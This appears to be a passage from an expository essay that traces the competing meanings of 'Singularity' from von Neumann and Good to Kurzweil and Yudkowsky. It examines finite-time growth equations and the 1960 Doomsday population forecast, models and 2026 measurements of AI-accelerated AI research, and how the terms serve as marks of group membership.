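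OpenAI's board had a large stake in whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the 2025 panel would have largely removed that conflict of interest. But a contract like this needs only one finding that AGI has arrived, so the panel would have made its most important decision with no precedents and billions of dollars at stake. A regulator classifying many systems every year could develop a consistent practice over time, as courts have with "reasonable". "AGI" might therefore work better as a regulatory category than as a trigger for ending a contract, though legislators have so far preferred to count computing operations.

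Two companies could avoid the problem by naming a published test and a pass mark. They might agree that their deal ends when three independent teams each score a system at 95% or higher on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. They would have to watch for training aimed at the test, but a court could enforce the clause, and deleting the word "AGI" from it would not change anyone's obligations.

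## The several meanings of "Singularity" from von Neumann to Kurzweil

Writers on the Singularity quote one another but make different claims, some of which conflict. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes a remark from the 1950s and I. J. Good's 1965 paper, and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book quotes all three. These quotations make the Singularity look more like a single idea than it is.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

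The oldest text is *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam for his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence of his own, so "singularity" may be his term rather than von Neumann's. The sentence describes an accelerating trend that appears to be approaching a break, but it doesn't mention intelligent machines or give a date. Later readers found more in it. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge took von Neumann to mean that the situation would become unknowable. Kurzweil took him to mean that progress is exponential,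 although growth can accelerate without being exponential.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, but did not call it a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why each machine could design a better one. If humans designed the first machine, and it is better at designing machines than they are, it could design one more intelligent than any that humans could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, provided each machine does what it is capable of.

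This is a mechanism, whereas Ulam had described a trend. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to use artificial neural circuits, but wouldn't speculate about later machines designed by other machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In a famous line, he also said that nobody would have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Vinge quoted that condition, but Kurzweil and Chalmers both ended the quotation just before it.

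Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in *Omni* magazine the next year. He argued that once people created minds greater than their own, history would reach a point as impenetrable to them as the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. The article was partly about the problem this created for novelists, who could set a story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between held technology back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

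Vinge's 1993 essay added that superhuman intelligence could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he also wrote that if engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex hardware, progress would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

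So Vinge used a trend to estimate when the Singularity would come, a mechanism like Good's to explain it, and a limit of knowledge to define it, as the point where "our models must be discarded". He was not quite consistent about the definition, calling superhuman intelligence the "essence" of the Singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. A superhuman machine that could not improve on itself would fit only the first description.

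### Kurzweil's trend and the date 2045

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period when technology will change so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He attributed this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which technology grows exponentially because people use each generation of it to make the next. He estimated that the rate of innovation was doubling every ten years and the power of information technology about every year.

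Kurzweil also expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster. But he saw this as a continuation of the existing trend once human brains became too slow to sustain it, and he said his formula already predicted it. He expected people to merge with the machines, so that civilization would "remain human", whereas Vinge had called the same future "Post-Human".

To show that the acceleration is very old, Kurzweil plotted milestones he chose from evolution and technology. The gaps between them shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. A second chart, combining fifteen lists of important events from different sources, shows a similar acceleration. The agreement is suggestive, but people who compile such lists may include more events from recent times because they know more about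 them.

A more basic difficulty is that an exponential curve has no special point. If the rate of innovation doubles every ten years, it will be about 11 times its 2000 level in 2035, 23 times in 2045 and 45 times in 2055. Someone at any of these dates would look back on slow change and forward to fast change. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the position of the knee depends on how one draws the graph. If the vertical axis covers ten times as large a range, the knee appears 33 years later.

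Kurzweil therefore needed more than the curve to arrive at 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, he expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough, so his date depends on a judgement about how much change counts as a Singularity. If computing capacity doubles every year, making the threshold a thousand times lower or higher would move the date about ten years earlier or later.

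In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept the main dates and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". He still expected AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to come around 2045, when people would have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers.

By his own figures, the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the eighteen years after the first book came out. That fits the doubling time of about sixteen months that he gives in the sequel. But doubling every year, the approximate rate he gave in 2005, would have produced a more than 260,000-fold increase. If the slower rate continued until 2045, a dollar would then buy about a thousandth of the computing power that yearly doubling from 2005 would imply. The figures are much better evidence that computing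 grows exponentially than that the Singularity will arrive in a particular year.

### Three schools and where they conflict

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste", and separated them into three schools. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim. The last column classifies each school by the kind of thing it describes.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Kind |
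|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Trend |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict them, so the future after they appear is absolutely unpredictable | Limit of knowledge |
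| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, leading rapidly to superintelligence | Mechanism |

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, but the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. The clearest contradiction is between trend and unpredictability. If we can use smooth curves to predict what technology will be like in 2099, then the future after superhuman AI is not absolutely unpredictable.

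A smooth trend also conflicts with a strong intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's curves cover a period when slow human brains did the inventing. If inventing speeds up to the pace of electronic circuits, one can't expect the old curve to hold. The two remaining schools conflict as well, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Someone who says that AI will rapidly become superintelligent and then run into physical limits is predicting events in a period that is unpredictable according to the strong event horizon claim.

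The schools are more useful for classifying claims than for classifying people, because the writers' views overlap. Vinge supported his predicted dates with the kind of evidence Kurzweil used, and Kurzweil accepted Good's feedback loop. Good declined to guess how later machines would work, a position close to Vinge's.

Yudkowsky also rejected some definitions altogether. One came from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who had once defined the Singularity as the time when technology will develop fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that nothing follows from this, and that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, "not just a definition". But the Extropians' definition is clearer than most, because in principle one could measure the rate of progress and find the peak, though only after it had passed.

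Later usage added another meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the Singularity as the point when technology radically transforms society, especially when artificial general intelligence "outpaces human intelligence". Anyone applying this threshold must first decide what counts as AGI.

### Whether weaker versions fit together

The three core claims are at least consistent. Suppose computing power keeps growing roughly as it has, and this eventually helps somebody build a machine that designs machines better than people can. Its successors then improve quickly, and people can say little about what those successors will do. In this story, which is more or less the one Vinge told, the trend describes the period before superhuman AI, the mechanism describes the transition, and the limit of knowledge applies afterwards.

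This makes it hard to give an exact date for the Singularity. One can use the trend to estimate roughly when the first superhuman machine will arrive, but one can't extend it beyond that point, because the machine may change it. Kurzweil extends it anyway, and expects AI at about the human level in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Vinge thought that the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even within a day or two. The two forecasts don't flatly contradict each other, because human-level AI isn't yet superhuman, but anyone who takes the intelligence explosion seriously would need a reason to expect a sixteen-year wait.

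The event horizon claim also has to become weaker. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version by saying that nobody can predict Deep Blue's moves without playing chess as well as Deep Blue. That is true of individual moves, but a poor player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor suggested that people might be like ants compared with the new intelligences and still predict some aspects of their behaviour.

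Vinge did not hold the strong version consistently either. He said that our models must be discarded, but then described the world after the Singularity. He thought superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech allows and might copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought people could make their best guesses by considering how such minds would differ from merely fast ones. Kurzweil similarly found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon. This leaves a weaker claim, that people will be unable to foresee most of the details. That is plausible, but it is also true of many ordinary inventions, so the uncertainty it describes differs from everyday uncertainty mainly in degree.

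The different claims made about the Singularity are compatible but independent. Technology could advance exponentially for another century without any machine that improves itself, a future Vinge dismissed as a "glut of technical riches". An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of stagnant hardware if someone found a much better algorithm. And a single superhuman machine might baffle everyone even if it couldn't build a better one.

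Evidence for one sense of "Singularity" is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. Cheaper computing supports the trend, but it doesn't show that AI is designing better AI. Testing for Good's mechanism would require measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to the next, and whether the gains are growing. A limit of knowledge is the hardest of the three to test. One could count failed forecasts, but forecasts also fail because forecasters are careless or unlucky.

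Of the three senses, the mechanism is the best candidate for a technical term because, as with "natural selection", researchers can tell from its description what to look for. Chalmers made it the "core sense" of the word, and LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, also concentrates on it. But the mechanism already has a clearer name, "intelligence explosion", which Good gave it in 1965.

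### What the word borrows from physics and mathematics

The comparison with physics is useful because it illustrates how a theory's own predictions can show where it stops working. General relativity, the standard theory of gravity, predicts that matter at the centre of a black hole reaches infinite density. Most physicists conclude that the theory fails there and that they need a better one, not that the density really is infinite. "A point where our models must be discarded" expresses the same idea, and it suits a forecaster whose growth curve has reached absurd values.

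Writers often confuse the centre of a black hole with its event horizon. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, for instance, places "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The edge is the event horizon, the boundary from within which not even light can escape, and nothing becomes infinite there. According to general relativity, a traveller could fall through the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing anything unusual, while people outside would never see what happened next.

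If the Singularity resembles the centre of a black hole, existing theories fail for everybody. If it resembles the horizon, the only problem is that people on this side can't see across, and those who live through it may find it ordinary. Kurzweil's account fits the horizon comparison, since he expects the break to appear abrupt to people with "unenhanced" brains, while those who merge with machines become intelligent enough to keep up. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is, whereas the limit of human foresight varies from person to person and moves as people learn.

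In mathematics, the standard example of a singularity is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. "Essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's article, is also a technical term. It means a point near which a function approaches neither a single value nor infinity. For example, e^(1/*x*) grows towards infinity as *x* approaches zero from above, but falls to zero as *x* approaches from below. Ulam may have intended the technical meaning as a mathematician's joke, or may only have meant a fundamental break.

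Exponential growth has no singularity of either sort. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite after a million years. Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially, is finite at every date too. He admits this in both books, and in the sequel he calls "Singularity" a metaphor that "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift". So he derives the Singularity from a trend, but his reason for the name is a limit of knowledge.

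Growth does reach infinity at a definite date if each doubling takes sufficiently less time than the one before. Chalmers calls one version of this the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems at the human level do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total time is

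2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. Yudkowsky used this argument in 1996 and, according to Chalmers, predicted a singularity by 2021, but later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers thought that such a process would "truly deserve the name", but that the laws of physics would stop it before it reached infinity. His core sense does not require one, because machines could go on designing better machines, and leave people far behind, at speeds that always remain finite.

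## Growth equations that contain a singularity, and the intelligence explosion

Solomonoff's sum reaches infinity after four years because each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and a single growth equation shows when one occurs:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

Here x is the quantity that grows, dx/dt is how much it grows per year, and k is a constant that scales the growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^ε. If ε (epsilon) is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the rate rises as x gets bigger, and if ε is negative, it falls.

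To find when x becomes infinite, put everything containing x on one side and integrate from the starting value x0:

x^−(1+ε) dx = k dt

(x0^−ε − x^−ε) / ε = k·t

When ε is positive, x^−ε shrinks to zero as x grows. The left side therefore never exceeds x0^−ε/ε, and x reaches infinity when k·t equals that amount:

t = 1 / (ε·k·x0^ε)

When ε is negative, the left side can grow without limit, so x is finite at every date. The table shows all three cases for x0 = 1 and k = 0.1.

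| Years | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Any positive ε leads to infinity in finite time, but a small ε can take a long time to get there. With ε = 0.05, the singularity moves from year 20 to year 200. After five years the three curves are within about 14% of each other, so someone with rough early data could easily pick the wrong one.

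### The population equation that ended on 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted such an equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* suggested that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive. The growth rate would then rise with population, making ε positive.

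The data gave an ε of about 1.01 and this formula for the population N in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula typically differed from the data by only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

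Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were partly joking in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960). Their formula, run backwards, put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. But they also wanted governments to limit families to about two children, and warned that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The press took up the joke, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

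The date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The formula stayed fairly accurate for longer than one might expect. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, when the true figure was about 5.3 billion, and the mathematician Brad Willms noted that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994 (*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). For 2020, however, it gives 27 billion. Even if the date is moved to 2032, the latest year its five-and-a-half-year margin of error allows, the formula with its other constants unchanged gives more than 30 billion people today.

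The growth rate shows the failure much earlier. It peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to reach 2.7% by 1990 and 5% by 2007. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes von Foerster's equation as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The second step failed, though the first still worked, because people who became richer and better educated mostly chose to have fewer children. Even if they had wanted as many as possible, pregnancy takes nine months, so the birth rate could not have risen forever. The formula still gave roughly the right population for about thirty years after the second step failed, which is a reason not to trust a growth curve merely because its latest values fit.

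A singularity in a model therefore marks a date by which the model must stop holding. According to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), the time population took to double was on course to reach zero in 2026, so something had to change. The change began within a decade of the paper's publication, but the equation could not show that it would come so soon, or whether it would be a famine, a new technology or smaller families.

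### Roodman and Nordhaus on economic growth

Alexander suggested that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers, without having to raise children first. If so, the relevant quantity is output rather than population. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman added random shocks so that the model produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

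Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, but also as a reason not to assume that growth will stay at a few per cent a year. The date is uncertain for two reasons. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the fitted pattern implies. Also, nobody recorded world output in ancient times, so the early figures rest largely on population estimates, and some of the acceleration in output is the acceleration in population that von Foerster found.

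The economist William Nordhaus looked instead for signs that a singularity was approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that rapid progress in computing can speed up the whole economy only if computing can replace other things. If computers become almost free but people still want houses, meals and haircuts, most spending will go to whatever has not become cheaper, and slow progress there will hold back total growth. If computers can substitute for workers easily enough, capital will earn a growing share of income, and growth will keep accelerating.

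Nordhaus tested US data for several measurable consequences of these conditions, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away, and he concluded that it was not near. His data predate generative AI, so they don't show what is happening now. But anyone can repeat the tests with newer data, so this is one of the few uses of "singularity" with an agreed way to check it.

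### Three loops that could drive an intelligence explosion

Roodman's equation describes the effect of a feedback loop without saying who invents what. Research on the intelligence explosion tries to fill in the steps. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops:

- **Software.** AI improves the algorithms and data used to train AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, so this loop has the shortest delay.
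- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, and better chips run more and better AI. Factories must adopt each design and print enough chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production.** Robots build and run more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

They expect the loops to start in this order because software research happens entirely on computers, while chip production needs advanced robots. A loop speeds up if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of output. For software, the output is efficiency, meaning how much AI one can get from the same chips.

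The number of doublings of output per doubling of input is *r*. If AI systems do all the research and software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If *r* is 1, the extra researchers offset the extra work and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is faster than the last and the process has a finite-time singularity. In the growth equation, ε = 1 − 1/r.

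Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much the outcomes vary across that range if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.6 years |
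| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

The estimate is thus compatible with anything from a speed-up that soon dies out to an intelligence explosion in little more than a year. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%. Their figure is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

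None of these processes would reach infinity. With *r* at 1.2, the doubling time in the table falls to three months after six doublings, and by then the time it takes to train a model would slow progress, unless AI shortened that too. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that software efficiency could improve by a factor of about 10¹³ before it hit physical limits.

They decline to say how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, because any threshold would be "fairly arbitrary". By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This definition is exact, but capabilities can become infinite only in an equation. The paper's term "self-sustaining acceleration" is more useful. It means that progress in AI would keep speeding up even if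 nobody added researchers or chips.

### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

The calculation above assumes that researchers are the only input, but AI researchers also need a lot of computing power to try out their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training of its products.

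How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. Suppose AI multiplies the supply of research labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If labour and computing are equally important and can partly replace each other, then under a standard economic formula research speeds up tenfold, the square root of 100. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, research doesn't speed up at all, because there are no extra chips for the extra researchers to use. One study used changes in prices and wages to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as inconclusive.

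A lack of computing power could also limit the value of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly when companies train very large models. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, even brilliant new ones will be of little use until somebody builds more chips. But it may only reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies were buying more chips every year and had little reason to search for methods that work well on a small scale.

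A loop can also run fast for a while and then stall. For example, training might have two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI might be able to improve only one of them. Making that stage a thousand times as efficient would almost halve the total computing, but making it a million times as efficient would save hardly any more. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where it can check its results cheaply, as in making code run faster, and less where a test is slow and expensive.

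Even with enough chips, progress would be delayed because some steps have to wait for others. Such limits on parallel work "could delay a technological singularity", according to the title of a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). None of this rules out an explosion that includes the chip loops, since these would supply the missing computing power. But that explosion would be slower, and people would see the factories being built.

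### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's 2010 argument is more general than any of these models. He claimed that once machines are more intelligent than people, far more intelligent machines will probably follow, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents them. His key premise is what he called the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a later version, in which an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

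The simple argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that each machine can design a more intelligent one, but the outcome depends on the size of each improvement. If every machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth generation is over 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

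Chalmers thought diminishing returns were unlikely to stop the process early. He observed that a fairly small difference in ability among humans seems to make a large difference to what they can design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but many of Turing's able contemporaries didn't invent the computer either, and he built on a century of mathematics.

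The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that reasons like these are much too weak to support such a dramatic conclusion. Several of his objections concern the same premise.

The most important is that good ideas get harder to find. A study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of chip density. Davidson and colleagues estimate a similar ratio for computing per dollar and research input.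 With returns that high, an industry that could have turned its own output into researchers would have accelerated. Software may give lower returns, which is why estimates of its *r* fall on both sides of 1.

Thorstad also pointed out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains, for example in the ratings of chess programs. A supporter of Chalmers can reply that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The reply is correct, but it weakens Chalmers's argument at least as much as Thorstad's. If nobody has a natural unit of intelligence, the claim that "an increase of δ" produces another increase of δ has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale.

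The remaining objections are that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips and energy have physical limits. Chalmers doubted that these limits lie close to the human level of intelligence. That seems right, since it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. A slow step is the more serious problem, and computing power is the leading candidate for that step.

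Thorstad is right that Chalmers did not establish the proportionality thesis. But his objections do not refute it, because they show that returns diminish but not how fast. Yudkowsky compared this question to how many further neutrons each neutron led to, on average, in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. While that number was below one, pulling out a control rod made the radiation rise and then level off. When the number reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes and would have kept doubling. The physicist Enrico Fermi could calculate the number in advance. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent number for AI research, so the alternative is to measure it.

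### Measuring the loop

The loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but Cunningham's team, which tried to measure it, stopped using the name as a technical term because people define it so differently. Two members of the team explain in a METR research note (2026) that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself without any human help. Depending on the definition, the loop began years ago or has not happened yet. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) keeps the term but adds the criterion that each system in a sequence must make the next improvement easier to produce, or larger for the same resources.

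Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. The leading models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI coding tools were useful. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

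The team called this a very rough calculation. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower, but the benefit per point also seems to be growing. Even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can have a large effect. Suppose its strength is 50%. A 1% improvement from outside, say from new chips, then leads to another 0.5%, which leads to 0.25%, and so on up to a total of 2%. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it slows to a stop if the outside improvements end.

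### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the most detailed outside measurement yet of acceleration inside a leading company. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

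According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

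The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That pattern no longer fits when the unreleased internal models are included.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's own claim covers only well-specified tasks. AI can check its own work most easily on these tasks, so progress on them may well be faster than progress in general. Readers also have to take much of the case on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the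 analysis of bottlenecks too.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, argued that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in steps:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
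2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so by now the increase must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is consistent with Cotra's result. But that result depends on the square-root formula in the second step, which describes a relationship between labour and computing that nobody has managed to measure. Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

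METR's assessment doesn't show that the acceleration compounds. In the growth equation, progress can double because k has doubled, with ε still at zero or below, or because ε is positive and x has grown. The equation contains a singularity only in the second case. The two cases are hard to distinguish with one year of data, just as the curves have barely separated in the first row of the table at the start of this section. A loop at half the strength needed to sustain itself would also double the pace, so the finding is compatible with the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Evidence for an explosion would be a growth rate that keeps rising with each generation of models, even when the company adds no chips or staff.

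The finding is still strong evidence that the mechanism Good described has begun to operate in a weak form, with people still involved. It also mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. This is far closer to an operational definition than "intelligence explosion" is, but people still disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. In early November, Cotra judged that Anthropic was past it, while the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic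 said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

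## The two words as marks of group membership

Using the words "AGI" and "Singularity", or pointedly refusing to, signals that the speaker belongs to a particular community. A listener can guess more about a stranger who talks about the Singularity, or who tells colleagues to "feel the AGI", than about one who mentions Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

A word marks group membership best when using it risks ridicule. Legg's colleagues rolled their eyes when he brought up AGI, so he learned something about the few people who would discuss it calmly. Suppose that one in ten applicants to an AI laboratory expects human-level AI soon. While outsiders still ridicule the word "AGI", 60% of these believers use it in their applications, and only 5% of the other applicants do. An applicant who writes "AGI" then has a 57% chance of being a believer. Once the word becomes respectable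 and 40% of the others use it too, the chance falls to 14%, barely above the 10% for all applicants. Insiders who still want to recognise each other then need a new word. This may be partly why people at AI companies began calling themselves "AGI-pilled" after "AGI" had appeared in newspapers and contracts.

### The Singularitarians

The Extropians, the technological optimists whose definition of the Singularity Yudkowsky rejected, enthusiastically created signs of group membership. The Observer (1995) reported that they had their own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and that some had taken new names. Max O'Connor had become Max More. Another member, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity.

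Mark Plus did little with the word "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky wanted to start a movement, and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, quotes him as saying that he asked Mark Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. Belief alone had been enough to make someone a Singularitarian, but *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined the word to mean someone who thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end".

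Two of the conditions for membership were meant to keep people out. A Singularitarian had to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology. Anyone who mixed in mysticism was a "poser", and Yudkowsky expected "a lot of loonies" once the movement went public. Members could have religious motives if they mentioned them "at most once". A Singularitarian also had to want the Singularity for everybody. Someone who hoped to be the first person uploaded to a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind was a "posthumanist" instead.

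The first aim Yudkowsky listed was to "add cohesiveness to the community", and another was to give meaning to the phrase "Singularitarians believe". Yet he defined the Singularity itself loosely. Members could expect anything from very fast economic growth to a planet rebuilt as tiny computers, and he thought the difference should hardly affect what they did. The group therefore had a fairly clear test for who was a Singularitarian but none for whether a Singularity had happened. This is sensible for a movement, because people can campaign together without agreeing on exactly what success would look like.

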